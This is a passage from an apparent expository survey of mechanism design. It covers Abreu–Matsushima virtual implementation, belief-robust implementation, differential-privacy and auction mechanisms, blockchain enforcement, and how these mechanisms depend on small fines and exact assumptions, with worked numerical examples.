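| 1 or 0 | b with probability 0.9, a with probability 0.1 |

If all the doctors are honest, each expects a utility of about 0.90, and a doctor who lies alone gets only about 0.88, so the rule is incentive compatible. But both types of doctor would prefer a joint lie in which all three always report results for a. The patient would then always receive b, which is worth about 0.98 to a doctor whose test favours a and almost 1 to one whose test favours b.

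Because of this lie, no finite mechanism works. In any finite mechanism, there is a combination of strategies that the doctors as a group like best. Each doctor's strategy in it is a best reply to the others', so strict deletion can never remove it. If the mechanism worked, this combination would produce the intended rule. But then the doctors could do better by all sending the messages meant for results that favour a, so the combination wouldn't be the one they like best.

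The condition often adds nothing to incentive compatibility, and the majority rule satisfies it because no joint lie can improve on a utility of 1. It matters mainly because it shows that the theorem requires the planner to be able to fine people separately. In 2007, Artemov and colleagues presented a characterisation without any such assumption, but the later version that Kunimoto describes assumes quasi-transferability.

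### Mechanisms that work whatever agents believe

All these results assume that the planner knows what each type believes. This is a strong assumption because, as Kunimoto explains, a type includes the agent's information about preferences, their beliefs about other people's information, their beliefs about other people's beliefs, and so on without end. Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would approximate reality only by repeatedly weakening its assumptions about common knowledge. Theorists call the resulting programme the Wilson doctrine.

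Soviet and later Russian researchers on the control of organisations never relied on such beliefs. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, they described uncertainty about agents as a set of possible parameters, without probabilities, and judged a mechanism by the worst case in that set.

Bergemann and Morris ask what a single mechanism can achieve whatever agents believe about one another. They describe each agent only by a payoff type, the part of the agent's type that concerns preferences, and assume that everyone knows which payoff types are possible and how they determine utilities. Incentive compatibility then takes a stronger, ex post form. If the others are honest, honesty must be best for every combination of their payoff types, not just on average. Measurability also becomes stronger, because two payoff types now count as separate only if no beliefs could give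 them the same preferences. Bergemann and Morris prove that both conditions are necessary, and that they are sufficient if the planner can reward each agent without benefiting the others.

A linear example shows how demanding this is. There are I agents and one object. Each agent has a private signal sᵢ between 0 and 1, and values the object at

vᵢ = sᵢ + w × (the sum of the other agents' signals).

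The weight w measures how much one agent's information matters to the others. If w is 0, each agent knows what the object is worth to them, and if w is 1, it is worth the same to everybody. An agent's expected value for the object depends on what they believe about the other agents' signals. With three agents, the possible values are as follows.

| | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with signal 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 1.2 |
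| Agent with signal 1 | 1 to 1.8 | 1 to 2.2 |

With w at 0.4 the two ranges don't overlap, so the planner can always tell a signal of 0 from a signal of 1, or any two signals more than 0.8 apart, by asking what the agent would pay. She can then use lotteries that depend on what the others have revealed. This narrows the relevant uncertainty about each of the other signals from 1 to 0.8, so she can separate signals more than 0.64 apart. The next round reduces this distance to about 0.51, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. With w at 0.6 the ranges overlap, so the procedure can't start.

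After k rounds, the smallest distance the planner can detect is (w(I − 1))ᵏ. If w is below 1/(I − 1), she can virtually implement every rule that is ex post incentive compatible. At or above that threshold, she can implement only constant rules. A weight of 0.4 is below the threshold for three agents, which is 1/2, but above the threshold for four, which is 1/3.

Giving the object to whoever values it most, with suitable payments, is ex post incentive compatible for any w up to 1. So with three agents and w between 0.5 and 1, honesty is an equilibrium whatever people believe, but no finite mechanism can rule out bad outcomes for all beliefs. Switching to Bayesian equilibrium does not help above the threshold, because in any finite mechanism, the messages agents can send in some equilibrium for some beliefs are exactly those that survive iterated deletion of strictly dominated messages. Deleting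 weakly dominated strategies as well does not help either.

Bergemann and Morris's general construction asks agents to choose lotteries and to guess one another's choices over many stages. But they show that a simpler mechanism is usually enough in a broad class of settings where a single number summarises everyone's information, as in the linear example. In these settings, if any mechanism works, one that asks each agent for their payoff type once usually works too.

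### Limits on what agents may believe

Artemov and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion by assuming the planner knows a little about agents' beliefs. For each agent, she has a finite list of possible first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about other people's payoff types. The list can be long, and beliefs about beliefs are unrestricted. She asks each agent to report a payoff type and a first-order belief. If different pairs always give different preferences over fixed lotteries, and the agents can be fined separately, she can virtually implement any rule that is incentive compatible for the beliefs on the list.

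The restriction on first-order beliefs makes the difference, since both papers allow any higher-order beliefs and use iterated deletion in finite mechanisms. Bergemann and Morris confirm this with a calculation in their linear example. If the planner knows that each agent's belief always puts at least 1 − d times as much probability on any event as a uniform distribution would, the condition for separating all signals becomes wd < 1/(I − 1). With three agents and w = 0.6, d must be below 5/6, so it is enough for slightly more than a sixth of each agent's belief to be uniform.

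The restriction also weakens the incentive requirement, because the planner needs honesty to be best only on average, for each belief on the list. Artemov and colleagues cite work by Philippe Jehiel and others showing that the stronger requirement, ex post incentive compatibility, generically allows only constant rules. Bergemann and Morris reply that it is achievable in many important economic settings, such as those where a single number describes each agent's information.

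Which result is more relevant depends on how seriously one takes the list. Bergemann and Morris object that measurability seems weak in the standard theory only because a typical fixed model ties each belief to a particular preference, which lets the planner infer the preference from the belief. They consider this link unnatural. With three agents and w at 0.6, an agent with a signal of 0.5 who expects the other signals to average 0.5 values the object at 1.1. So does an agent with a signal of 0.44 who expects an average of 0.55. If both combinations are possible, the planner can't distinguish the two agents by asking what they would pay.

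A finite list will rarely contain two combinations that match exactly, which is why Artemov and colleagues call their condition generic. But a long list is likely to contain some that nearly match, which makes γ tiny. The planner's mechanism would still work in theory for every belief on the list, but it would depend on people responding to tiny differences between lotteries.

When people play the same game repeatedly, learning from past payoffs can replace knowledge of the other players, as in the 2025 simulations of correlated equilibrium. A mechanism that people play only once must still be incentive compatible, because a type that gains by imitating another can do so immediately.

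## The same device in large populations, auctions and contracts

Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism follows a recipe that also works without long lists of reports. The planner uses a main rule under which nobody can gain much by lying, and with small probability she switches to a backup rule under which every lie is costly. Suppose a lie gains an agent at most g under the main rule and costs them at least c under the backup rule. If the planner uses the backup rule with probability ε, honesty is strictly best whenever

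εc > (1 − ε)g.

The backup rule can ignore the planner's goal, since she rarely uses it. The hard part is making g so small that ε can be small too. Abreu and Matsushima did this by splitting the main decision into pieces. A large population can also make g small, because one report among a million rarely affects the outcome. In some auctions, g is already zero.

### When one report barely changes the outcome

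Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, consider a planner who chooses from a finite set of alternatives, such as possible sites for two new schools. Each alternative s has a score F(s) between 0 and 1 that depends on the agents' reports, and the planner wants a high score. With n agents, changing one report may change any alternative's score by at most 1/n. Average utility meets this condition if everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1.

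A small effect on the scores can still have a large effect on the decision. If two alternatives are almost tied, a single report can tip the choice from one to the other. Nissim and colleagues therefore use the exponential mechanism, devised by Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar, which chooses each alternative s with probability proportional to

exp(nρF(s)/2),

where ρ is a small positive number set by the planner. If nρ is large, alternatives with nearly the highest score get almost all the probability.

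This mechanism satisfies differential privacy, a standard from research on data protection. A random procedure is ρ-differentially private if changing one person's data never multiplies the probability of any result by more than e^ρ. (Most papers write ε for ρ, but here ε is the probability of the backup rule.) When ρ is small, an outsider who sees the result learns little about any one person, because each person's data has little effect on the probability of any result.

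Changing one report changes nF(s) by at most 1, so it changes the expression above by a factor of at most e^(ρ/2). To get probabilities, the planner divides by the sum of these expressions over all the alternatives, which also changes by a factor of at most e^(ρ/2). Each alternative's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ρ. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, a lie can raise an agent's expected utility by at most e^ρ − 1, which is less than 2ρ if ρ is below 1.

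Reporting honestly is then nearly optimal, but so is every other report. Suppose a monopolist must charge either 0.5 or 1 for a product that costs nothing to copy, and each buyer values it at slightly more than one of these prices. Claiming the lower value always makes the lower price a little more likely, so doing so is a dominant strategy for every buyer. If all the buyers actually have the higher value, the seller earns about half what she could.

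### A backup rule that tests everybody at once

To make honesty strictly better than lying, Nissim and colleagues add a "commitment mechanism". It draws an alternative at random, independently of the reports, then makes each agent use it in the way that would be best for them if their report were true. In the school example, the planner picks two sites at random and sends each child to the one nearer the address their family reported. A family that lies cannot influence where the schools open, but their child may have a longer walk.

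Suppose that for every possible lie, the planner draws with probability at least p an alternative at which that lie costs the agent at least γ. A lie then costs at least pγ on average under the commitment mechanism. If she uses this mechanism with probability ε and the exponential mechanism otherwise, honesty is strictly best when

εpγ ≥ 2ρ.

Dictator lotteries would not work as the backup rule here. Each agent would be the dictator with probability only 1/n, so a lie would lower the agent's expected utility by about εγ/n, and ρ would have to be below εγ/(2n). Then the exponent nρF(s)/2 could not exceed εγ/4, and the exponential mechanism would choose almost uniformly at random however many agents there were. The commitment mechanism avoids this because it penalises every liar at once.

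The planner also can't rely on the commitment mechanism alone to deter lies. Suppose each buyer values the product at either 1/n or slightly more than 1, and the monopolist sets the price at 1/n or 1, whichever would earn more if the reports were true. If everyone else reports the low value, a buyer who truthfully reports the high value raises the price from 1/n to 1. This buyer gains almost a full unit by lying, and a rare penalty cannot outweigh that gain.

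### How many people it takes

A larger ρ makes the exponential mechanism more accurate but also increases the temptation to lie, so the planner has to use the commitment mechanism more often. With |S| alternatives, the exponential mechanism's expected score falls short of the best possible by at most (4/(nρ)) ln(nρ|S|/2). Nissim and colleagues balance the two errors by setting

ρ = √[(pγ/n) ln(npγ|S|/2)] and ε = 2ρ/(pγ).

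Once n is large enough for ε to be below one, the total shortfall is at most

6√[ln(npγ|S|/2)/(pγn)].

This equals 3ε, of which ε comes from the commitment mechanism and 2ε from the exponential mechanism. As the population grows, the bound falls roughly in proportion to √(ln n/n). If one report can change the score by d/n instead of 1/n, the same formula holds with n/d in place of n.

Suppose people live at eleven evenly spaced points along a street of length 1, and the planner wants to place two schools to minimize the average walk. There are 121 ways to assign the two schools to points. For the commitment mechanism, she picks one of the ten pairs of neighbouring points at random, so p is 0.1. If the schools open at 0.3 and 0.4, someone who lives at 0.3 but reports 0.4 will be sent to the wrong school and walk 0.1 further. Every other lie can lengthen the liar's walk by at least as much,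 so γ is 0.1 and pγ is 0.01.

| Number of people | Probability of the commitment mechanism | Largest possible excess in the average walk |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 21% | 0.63 |
| 1 million | 7.3% | 0.22 |
| 10 million | 2.5% | 0.075 |
| 100 million | 0.85% | 0.025 |

With a million people, a liar gains less than 0.00073 under the exponential mechanism and loses at least 0.00073 from the threat of the commitment mechanism.

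The guarantee is weak for a city of this size. A planner could ignore all the reports, build schools at 0.2 and 0.7, and still keep everyone's walk to 0.3 or less. The true error is probably well below the bound, since in the proof every use of the commitment mechanism counts as a complete failure. On a coarser map, with five points instead of eleven, the bound for a million people falls to about 0.09.

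The mechanism has a large advantage over the 1992 one when agents know their own preferences. Honesty is then strictly dominant, so one round of deletion is enough and nobody has to think about how others reason. If an agent's utility depends on what others know, honesty is only an equilibrium, and there may be others. The planner's goal also doesn't have to be incentive compatible, as it does in virtual implementation with incomplete information. However, the error depends on the size of the population, so the planner can't make it as small as she likes for a fixed group.

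The method still works when types are finely graded, but the error falls more slowly, in proportion to (ln n)/n^(1/3). If people can live anywhere on the street, no fixed penalty applies to every lie, because the penalty for a tiny lie is close to zero. Nissim and colleagues show that honesty still dominates any large lie, and that the remaining small lies do little harm.

The planner can use the commitment mechanism only where people have something to do after the decision, such as attending a school or buying a product, and she can dictate what they do. For any two types, there must also be an alternative that they would use differently. Elections usually don't meet these conditions, because voters have nothing to do after the result.

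The exponential mechanism adds two conditions. First, no one person can have a large effect on the score, which rules out maximising revenue from the sale of a single item. If every buyer values the item at 0, raising one buyer's value to 1 raises the maximum revenue from 0 to 1. Second, the number of alternatives can't grow too fast with the population, as it does when the planner must pair everybody up.

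### Auctions in which honesty is already weakly best

In a second-price auction, honest bidding is only weakly dominant, because a lie often doesn't change the bidder's payoff. A bidder who is going to lose, for example, can bid any lower amount with the same result. This allows some strange equilibria, such as one in which one bidder always bids more than the item could be worth to anyone and the others all bid zero.

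Escudé and Sinander (2018), in *Strict Strategy-Proofness*, show that an arbitrarily small random element removes such equilibria. Suppose a bidder with value t, between 0 and 1, gets the item with probability x(t) after an honest report. Honesty is strictly dominant exactly when, for any reports by the others, x rises strictly with the bidder's report and the bidder's expected payment is

x(t)t − ∫₀ᵗ x(s)ds,

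plus an amount that does not depend on their own report. A bidder who reports r instead of t then loses

∫ᵣᵗ [x(s) − x(r)]ds,

which is positive if x is strictly increasing. In a second-price auction, x is 0 below the highest rival bid and 1 above it. A lie that stays on the same side of that bid therefore costs nothing, and the seller only needs to give the flat parts a slight slope.

Escudé and Sinander do this by running the usual auction with probability 1 − ε and otherwise allocating the item at random, with chances proportional to the bids. Their formula needs a small correction when all the rivals report zero, because any positive bid then wins for certain.

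A random price avoids the problem. With probability ε, the seller picks one of the n bidders and a price between 0 and 1, both uniformly at random, and sells to that bidder at that price if their reported value is at least the price. A bidder who values the item at t but reports r then loses ε(t − r)²/(2n) on average. With two bidders and ε = 0.01, the average loss from reporting 0.2 instead of 0.4 is 0.0001. Because the main auction gives bidders no reason to lie, it doesn't matter that the loss approaches zero for very small lies.

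Escudé and Sinander present their theorem as a contribution to virtual implementation, since it replaces a mechanism with an arbitrarily close one that is strictly truthful. But they start from mechanisms in which honesty is already weakly dominant, whereas Abreu and Matsushima start from almost any rule and have to create the incentive for honesty. The auction result is therefore narrower. It also assumes that payments are possible, that a single number describes each bidder, and that bidders know what the item is worth to them. Under these assumptions, the seller needs no fines or repeated reports and can make her revenue loss as small as she likes.

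### Finding out what a buyer believes

Economists also use Abreu–Matsushima mechanisms in proofs, to guarantee what would happen if somebody did something unexpected. In *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*, Nishimura (2021) studies a seller who knows the quality of an item and proposes the terms of sale. The buyer also has private information and may learn something about the quality from the proposal.

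In one of Nishimura's examples, an item is equally likely to be of low quality, worth 0 to the seller, or of high quality, worth 100. The buyer is equally likely to be keen or lukewarm.

| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a lukewarm buyer | 400 | 700 |
| Worth to a keen buyer | 500 | 800 |

Suppose the seller proposes that both sides report their types. If she reports low quality, the item sells for 400. If she reports high quality, a keen buyer pays 800 and a lukewarm buyer gets nothing. When both are honest, a seller with a high-quality item gains 350 on average. But in another equilibrium, she always reports low quality and the buyer always claims to be lukewarm, so the item always sells for 400 and she gains only 300.

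This second equilibrium makes it harder to predict which proposals sellers will make. A common test, the intuitive criterion, rejects an equilibrium if some type of seller could profit from an unexpected proposal when the buyer attributes it only to sellers who might gain from it. The test is inconclusive if the new proposal could lead to several outcomes. Nishimura solves this problem by letting the seller propose an Abreu–Matsushima mechanism with a unique outcome.

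The mechanism first uses small lotteries to induce the seller to report quality truthfully and the buyer to report truthfully whether they are keen. The buyer also states the probability that the item is of high quality, and a scoring rule compares this statement with the seller's report. A scoring rule needs an observable event, and the seller's report can serve as one because the lottery has already made it reliable. If the buyer believes the probability is 70% but states 50%, the loss under the quadratic scoring rule is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, multiplied by the small weight the mechanism gives the rule.

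Both parties then repeat their types and the buyer's belief K times, and the first to lie pays the other a small fine. Each piece of the decision uses the seller's preferred terms if the reported belief makes trade attractive to the buyer, and otherwise there is no trade.

With this tool, Nishimura proves that only the seller's lowest equilibrium payoffs pass the test. In the example, these are 400 with a low-quality item and 350 with a high-quality one. Always trading at 550 is also an equilibrium and would give her 550 and 450 respectively, but it fails the test. The outcome that passes is inefficient, because a lukewarm buyer never gets a high-quality item, even though it is worth 600 more to them than to the seller.

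Some of the mechanism's usual requirements are easy to meet here. Two parties are enough because the proposed terms are already incentive compatible. The number of reports is not a practical drawback, since nobody plays the mechanism in equilibrium and the proof only needs the seller to be able to propose it. It is harder to ensure that the buyer's belief after a surprise proposal is common knowledge. Equilibrium theory assumes this, but a real seller would have to know how the buyer would interpret a proposal neither of them expected.

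### Fines without a court

All these mechanisms need someone to carry out the outcome and collect the payments. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement*, replace that person with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically and can't be altered by any participant. The parties to an agreement each pay a deposit, carry out the agreement outside the blockchain, and show one another what they have done. The program can't check whether anyone delivered the goods, so each party reports who broke the agreement, and the program uses these reports to determine who is guilty and fine them.

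Lotteries cannot make the parties report honestly. By the time they report, only money is left to allocate, and their preferences over money are the same whether or not somebody cheated, so even virtual implementation is impossible.

Matsushima and Noda avoid this problem by assuming that each party has a small chance of preferring to tell the truth, and perhaps a smaller chance of preferring to lie. Each party gives every defendant a number from 0 (innocent) to 1 (guilty), and pays a small fine proportional to the average squared difference between their number and the others'. The program convicts a defendant if more than half of the other parties give a number above 1/2.

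Ordinary parties don't care about the verdict on anybody else, and can't influence the verdict on themselves. They only want to match the average report they expect from the others. Suppose 2% of people always tell the truth, 1% always lie, and the defendant is guilty. If the fines are very small, the truthful report 1 and the liars report 0. The number m that ordinary parties report must then satisfy

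m = 0.97m + 0.02,

so m is 2/3, and they vote to convict. If the defendant is innocent, they report 1/3 and vote to acquit. The honest few thus do the job that dictator lotteries do in the 1992 mechanism, by giving the small fines a true report to work from.

Iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies leads to this outcome, but with these percentages it takes about 47 rounds to rule out ordinary parties voting to convict an innocent defendant, and more if honest people are rarer. The design therefore still depends on a long chain of reasoning.

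Suppose a seller and two buyers use the program to enforce an auction. Convicting one of them requires both of the others to vote for it, so a cheat escapes about 2% of the time, and an innocent party loses their deposit about once in 10,000 cases. To deter cheating, the fine must be about 2% larger than the most anyone could gain from it. Matsushima and Noda also give a more elaborate design that protects innocent parties from false charges.

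The program makes the planner's commitment credible, which the earlier theorems assume. It also suits situations where the parties can see exactly who complied. But each party must be able to prove their conduct to the others and lock up a deposit larger than anything they could gain by cheating. People who prefer the truth must also outnumber those who prefer to lie. If they are outnumbered, ordinary parties vote to acquit the guilty and convict the innocent.

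Unlike a court, the program does not check whether the agreement is legal. Suppose two bidders who each value an item at v agree to bid zero in an auction, with the winner paying the loser v/2. No court would enforce this agreement, but deposits of slightly more than v/2 would enforce it. The agreement never appears on the blockchain, so a regulator who reads the program can learn that an agreement exists, but not who made it or what it says. Matsushima (2019) had already warned in *Blockchain Disables Real-World Governance* that smart contracts could let cartels enforce illegal agreements without relying on courts, trusted intermediaries or reputation.

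## Dependence on tiny penalties and exact parameters

Matsushima and Noda's deposits have to exceed anything a party could gain by cheating. The 1992 mechanism deliberately uses small incentives, which shrink further as the planner approximates her rule more closely. Suppose one unit of utility in the Borda example is worth $10,000 to each agent, so that their best and worst outcomes are $20,000 apart. With ε at 0.01, the incentives come to the following amounts.

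| | Utility | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's gain from a true report of their own preferences | 0.003 | $30 |
| First-deviator fine | 0.002 | $20 |
| Fine for each false report in the list | 0.0000005 | Half a cent |

With ε at 0.001, the lottery gain would be $3 and the fine for the first deviator would be $2. A design with such small incentives may work only if the model is exactly right about what people want, what the planner knows and what she can enforce.

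### Motives that the model leaves out

Suppose the state is θ′, and agent 1 would pay $60 to hide that they prefer c to b. Claiming the preferences of state θ costs agent 1 $30 in the lottery and at most $25 in fines, so this lie is now a dominant choice. The other agents can work that out, and the planner fines them for departing from agent 1's report, so the usual chain of deletions leads all three to report θ in every place. The planner then almost always chooses a instead of c. With ε at 0.001, a motive worth $6 would be enough to produce this result.

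Embarrassment, a wish for privacy and the effort of finding things out stay the same size when the planner reduces ε, but spite depends on how much harm a lie does. If agent 1 tells this lie while agents 2 and 3 are honest, those two pay $25 each in fines. The change in the lottery also costs agent 2 $60 and gives agent 3 $30. Agent 1 gives up $30 to do $80 of net harm, which makes sense only for someone who values a dollar of harm to others at more than 37 cents. Reducing ε and the fines in the same proportion leaves that threshold unchanged.

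The effort of reasoning is also less of a threat than it seems, because the honest message is the simplest to send. Someone unwilling to follow a thousand rounds of reasoning may well report the truth.

Any theory built on strict preferences includes some slight ones. A shopper who barely prefers one brand may buy the other for no good reason, but the mistake matters about as little as the preference did. In the 1992 mechanism, however, a $30 incentive supports a report that everyone else has to match, so if that incentive fails, a decision worth thousands of dollars can change.

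### A slight preference for honesty

A small fixed motive can also help the planner. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, assume some agent prefers to tell the truth when their report makes no material difference to them. In the renovation example, the owner and the contractor each report the state, and the court follows the owner's report. If the reports differ, the owner pays a fine and the contractor pays nothing.

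The contractor's report never affects the contractor's own payoff, so even the slightest preference for honesty makes telling the truth strictly dominant. Once the owner expects the contractor to report truthfully, the owner can avoid the fine only by doing the same. If the fine exceeds anything the owner could gain by changing the outcome, two rounds of deleting strictly dominated reports leave only the truthful ones. The mechanism needs no lottery and gives exactly the prescribed outcome.

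Kartik and colleagues call their main condition separable punishment. For each prescribed outcome, there must be an alternative that the honest agent likes exactly as well and that the other agent always likes less than the right outcome. Large fines satisfy the condition, and so does the power to leave one trader with no goods. The mechanism works even when nobody's preferences depend on the state. For instance, a court may want compensation to match the damage, even though the plaintiff always wants more and the defendant always wants to pay less.

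In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux explain why such a small motive has such a large effect. Once agents care about their messages as well as the outcome, every rule satisfies the counterpart of Maskin monotonicity. Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen used the idea for Nash implementation in 2011, but their general mechanism relied on integer games. Matsushima's two 2008 articles had already combined it with lotteries and fines. His mechanisms need only small fines, whereas the two-round mechanism may need a large penalty.

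The design is weak because the contractor's only reason to tell the truth is a preference for honesty. Suppose the contractor values telling the truth at $5 and the owner's fine is $20,000. A contractor who values each dollar of harm to the owner at more than a fortieth of a cent would rather lie. The owner could also pay the contractor slightly more than $5 to confirm a false report. The design therefore replaces a weak material incentive with a weak moral one, and it is more sensitive to spite than the 1992 mechanism is in the Borda example.

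### When agents have to find out the state

So far the agents have known the state at no cost. Suppose instead that θ and θ′ are equally likely, and that each agent must pay for an investigation to learn which is true. If agents 2 and 3 report θ throughout without investigating, knowing the state helps agent 1 only in the dictator lottery. A guess is right half the time, so knowing the state is worth half of $30, or $15. If an investigation costs more than that, there is an equilibrium in which nobody investigates and everybody reports θ.

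Pei and Strulovici (2024), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, prove that part of this problem affects every finite mechanism. If learning costs are above some threshold, there is always an equilibrium in which no agent learns the state, so even virtual implementation is impossible for any rule that isn't constant. Larger payments don't help, because payments depend only on messages. If the other agents' messages don't vary with the state, an agent benefits from learning it only by getting an outcome they prefer.

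In the Borda example, their argument gives a threshold of at most $5,000, because no menu can make the information worth more than that to agent 1. Agents 2 and 3 would pay nothing for it, because their preferences are the same in both states. A threshold therefore exists in general, but the gap between $5,000 and $15 arises because the 1992 mechanism so rarely uses agent 1's lottery.

Pei and Strulovici also give a positive result for a planner who wants a good equilibrium but accepts that there may be bad ones. In their example, a chief executive hires two experts to review a contract that is more likely to be flawed than sound. Each expert probably cares only about bonuses and the cost of the review, but there is a small chance that an expert is biased or cannot judge the contract.

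Paying the experts whenever they agree can fail badly if there is a tiny chance that the first expert has a large stake in rejecting the contract. The second expert may have information that makes this more likely than not, and will then report a flaw without reading anything. The first expert may think the second is probably in that position, and so on. In one of Pei and Strulovici's examples, these suspicions spread until both experts always report a flaw, however small the original chance of bias.

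In their mechanism, each expert can send one of three messages: "flawed", "sound", or a confession that the expert wants the contract signed. The executive signs unless either expert says "flawed". Both experts receive the same bonus, as follows.

| | Other says "flawed" | Other confesses | Other says "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says "flawed" | Medium | Small | None |
| Expert confesses | Small | Small | None |
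| Expert says "sound" | None | None | Large |

The large bonus stops suspicion from spreading. An unbiased expert now stops reporting honestly only if the other is clearly more likely than not to report a flaw regardless, so each link in the chain of suspicion has to be less probable than the one before. An expert biased towards signing can't get the contract signed alone, because the other can still say "flawed". Such an expert can confess instead of falsely saying "sound". Confessing leads to the same decision and pays more often, because the contract is probably flawed.

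With n states, the mechanism needs 2n − 1 messages per expert, however accurate the planner wants the mechanism to be. If a review costs c and the contract is sound with probability q, total expected bonuses can be as low as 4c/(1 − 2q) + 4c. For a review costing $1,000, that is $14,000 when q is 30% and $44,000 when q is 45%. An executive who can put an upper limit on the experts' costs can drop the confession and pay less.

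This mechanism works however strong the experts' biases are, provided that biased experts are rare. If they are not rare, Pei and Strulovici prove that no finite mechanism works for any rule that isn't constant. Ordinary experts also have a reason to play a bad equilibrium. Two who always say "sound" without reading the contract would collect the largest bonus every time and save the cost of the review. Abreu and Matsushima set out to eliminate unwanted equilibria of this kind.

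### What the planner has to know

The conditions on the fines and the number of pieces are inequalities, so the planner does not have to set her parameters exactly. If she knows an upper bound on D and a lower bound on γ, she can satisfy the conditions with a margin.

The numbers in the Borda example were chosen for an agent 1 who values b and c one unit apart, and they leave little margin for error. If the true difference were 0.8, the lottery gain would be $24, less than the $25 in fines that a lie might avoid, and the first round of deletion could fail. Halving the first-deviator fine to $10, doubling the list to 2,001 places and keeping the tiny fines to $2 in total would make the first round work for any difference above 0.4.

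With that much slack, the planner's list doesn't need to include the agent's exact preferences. An agent whose true type is missing picks the listed type whose lottery they like best. If they prefer that lottery to every other by more than the possible fines, the rest of the proof still works, and everyone reports that type. The planner then follows her rule for it.

A lower limit for γ is harder to find when possible types are very similar. Suppose agent 1 always values a at 2 and c at 0, and the planner is unsure how much they value b. If only two values are possible, and they are x apart, she can offer b or a lottery between a and c that is worth the midpoint of those values. An agent who lies then loses x/2. But suppose b could be worth any multiple of x from 0 to 2. She now has to draw one of 2/x midpoints at random, and a lie of one step matters only if she draws the midpoint between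 the true value and the reported one. The agent therefore loses x/2 with probability x/2, so γ falls to x²/4.

| Distance between neighbouring values of b | γ with two possible values | γ with all multiples from 0 to 2 | Reports needed in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | About 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | About 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | About 8 million |

(The last column uses the general formula, with ε at 0.01 and all of it reserved for agent 1.)

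So a planner who knows less about preferences has to rely on weaker incentives, even with a menu designed for the purpose. She can partly avoid this by treating similar types as one. This is harmless if her rule prescribes the same outcome for those types, but it can matter if the rule has a sharp threshold, because a small difference in one agent's preferences may then change the outcome for everyone else.

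### Small probabilities and expected utility

Agents in the mechanism must weigh changes of about a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of an outcome. Suppose the state is θ, and agents 2 and 3 treat an extra 0.1% chance of c as though it were 1%. One piece of the decision then feels worth about $100 to each of them instead of $10. If both plan to lie in the same place, neither will give up that piece to avoid a $20 fine.

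If people's reactions to small changes fade smoothly towards zero, the planner can fix this by dividing the decision into smaller pieces. The dictator lotteries are harder to fix because they rely on expected utility theory, which implies that an agent who prefers one lottery to another will still prefer it when the choice is only a 1% part of a larger gamble. Without that assumption, agent 1's favourite entry on the menu might depend on whether the other 99% leads to a or c. Their best report about themselves would then depend on what they expect the others to say, so it might no longer be dominant. Kartik and colleagues object that the 1992 result relies "quite critically" on this linearity in probabilities.

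Matsushima's *Implementation without Expected Utility* (2018) removes the dictator lotteries by assuming that the planner can observe the state after carrying out the decision. The agents' repeated reports determine the outcome, as in the 1992 mechanism, but the planner waits to learn the true state and uses it to decide whom to fine.

Matsushima's proof assumes only that agents like money and that small changes in money or probabilities have small effects on their preferences. By continuity, if K is large enough, no change in a single piece outweighs the fine. Iterated strict dominance then eliminates lies one place at a time, as before, so with at least three agents the mechanism implements every rule exactly. The fines can be as small as the planner likes, and honest agents never pay them. The same device works for two agents, and for agents who know different things, if the rule is ex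 post incentive compatible.

This answer is convincing when the truth eventually comes out, for example if a follow-up survey shows whether a new road was worth building. It doesn't help the court that can never check how often the plumber turned up. It also still requires the long chain of deletions, and it doesn't cover people who treat certainty as special, because their preferences jump when a sure outcome becomes slightly uncertain.

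### Carrying out the draws, and side deals

The dictator lottery gives agents less reason to be honest if they doubt that the planner will carry it out. Suppose they think that half the time the lottery comes up, she will quietly choose the outcome the rule prescribes instead. Agent 1's gain from honesty then falls from $30 to about $15, below the $25 in possible fines. The agents can't check this from a single outcome, because an honest planner would also carry out the main decision about 99% of the time. The planner could solve this with a public draw or a program she can't alter.

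Neither would stop the participants from undoing the result. Suppose the court's menu for the owner contains an order for the contractor to rebuild the kitchen and an order to rebuild the bathroom. The kitchen is worth $6,000 to the owner and costs the contractor $10,000, while the bathroom is worth $2,000 to the owner and costs $14,000. Without renegotiation, the owner gains $4,000 by reporting a preference for the kitchen. But both sides would be better off if the contractor paid the owner to drop either order.

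If they split the savings equally, the owner gets $8,000 whichever order the court makes, so the owner has no reason to report honestly. If the bathroom cost any more to rebuild, the owner would do better by lying. In other cases, renegotiation leaves some incentive to report honestly, but the planner has to base the menu on what the agents would get after bargaining.

Mechanisms without lotteries can also have this problem. Maskin and Sjostrom note that many mechanisms rely on very bad outcomes to deter lies, and stop working if agents can renegotiate those outcomes. They report that the possibility of renegotiation makes implementation much harder with two agents, but that the general results seem to survive in economic settings with three or more. The 1992 mechanism is more vulnerable than most in one respect, because it carries out some unwanted outcomes even when everybody is honest,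 which would give participants a reason to renegotiate.

The small fines also make collusion easy to sustain. Suppose agents 2 and 3 agree to lie throughout the list in state θ. Either could break the agreement by telling the truth only in the first position, which would save a $20 fine but lose a piece worth about $10. An $11 deposit would remove this temptation, and friendship might too. To make the agreement itself unprofitable, the planner would need a fine of about $9,900.

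### Larger fines and honest mistakes

In the 1992 mechanism, the fine has to stay below the lottery gain, so the planner can't raise it freely. The 1994 version allows fines of any size. Large fines would outweigh most stray motives, discourage collusion and shorten the list, but they would also punish mistakes more heavily.

Suppose each agent accidentally gives the wrong profile in one report in a thousand. With 1,001 places and a $20 fine for the first deviator, an honest agent loses about $6 on average. With a single place, the fine is slightly more than $40,000, about twice the difference between the agent's best and worst outcomes. An honest agent rarely pays it, but loses about $40 on average.

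The small first-deviator fine deters a lie only if nobody has made an earlier mistake, and a long list gives agents many chances to make one. If agents slip once in a thousand reports, by about place 235 there is a better than even chance that somebody already has. Agents 2 and 3 could both lie from there on, because the expected fine would matter less to them than a piece of the decision.

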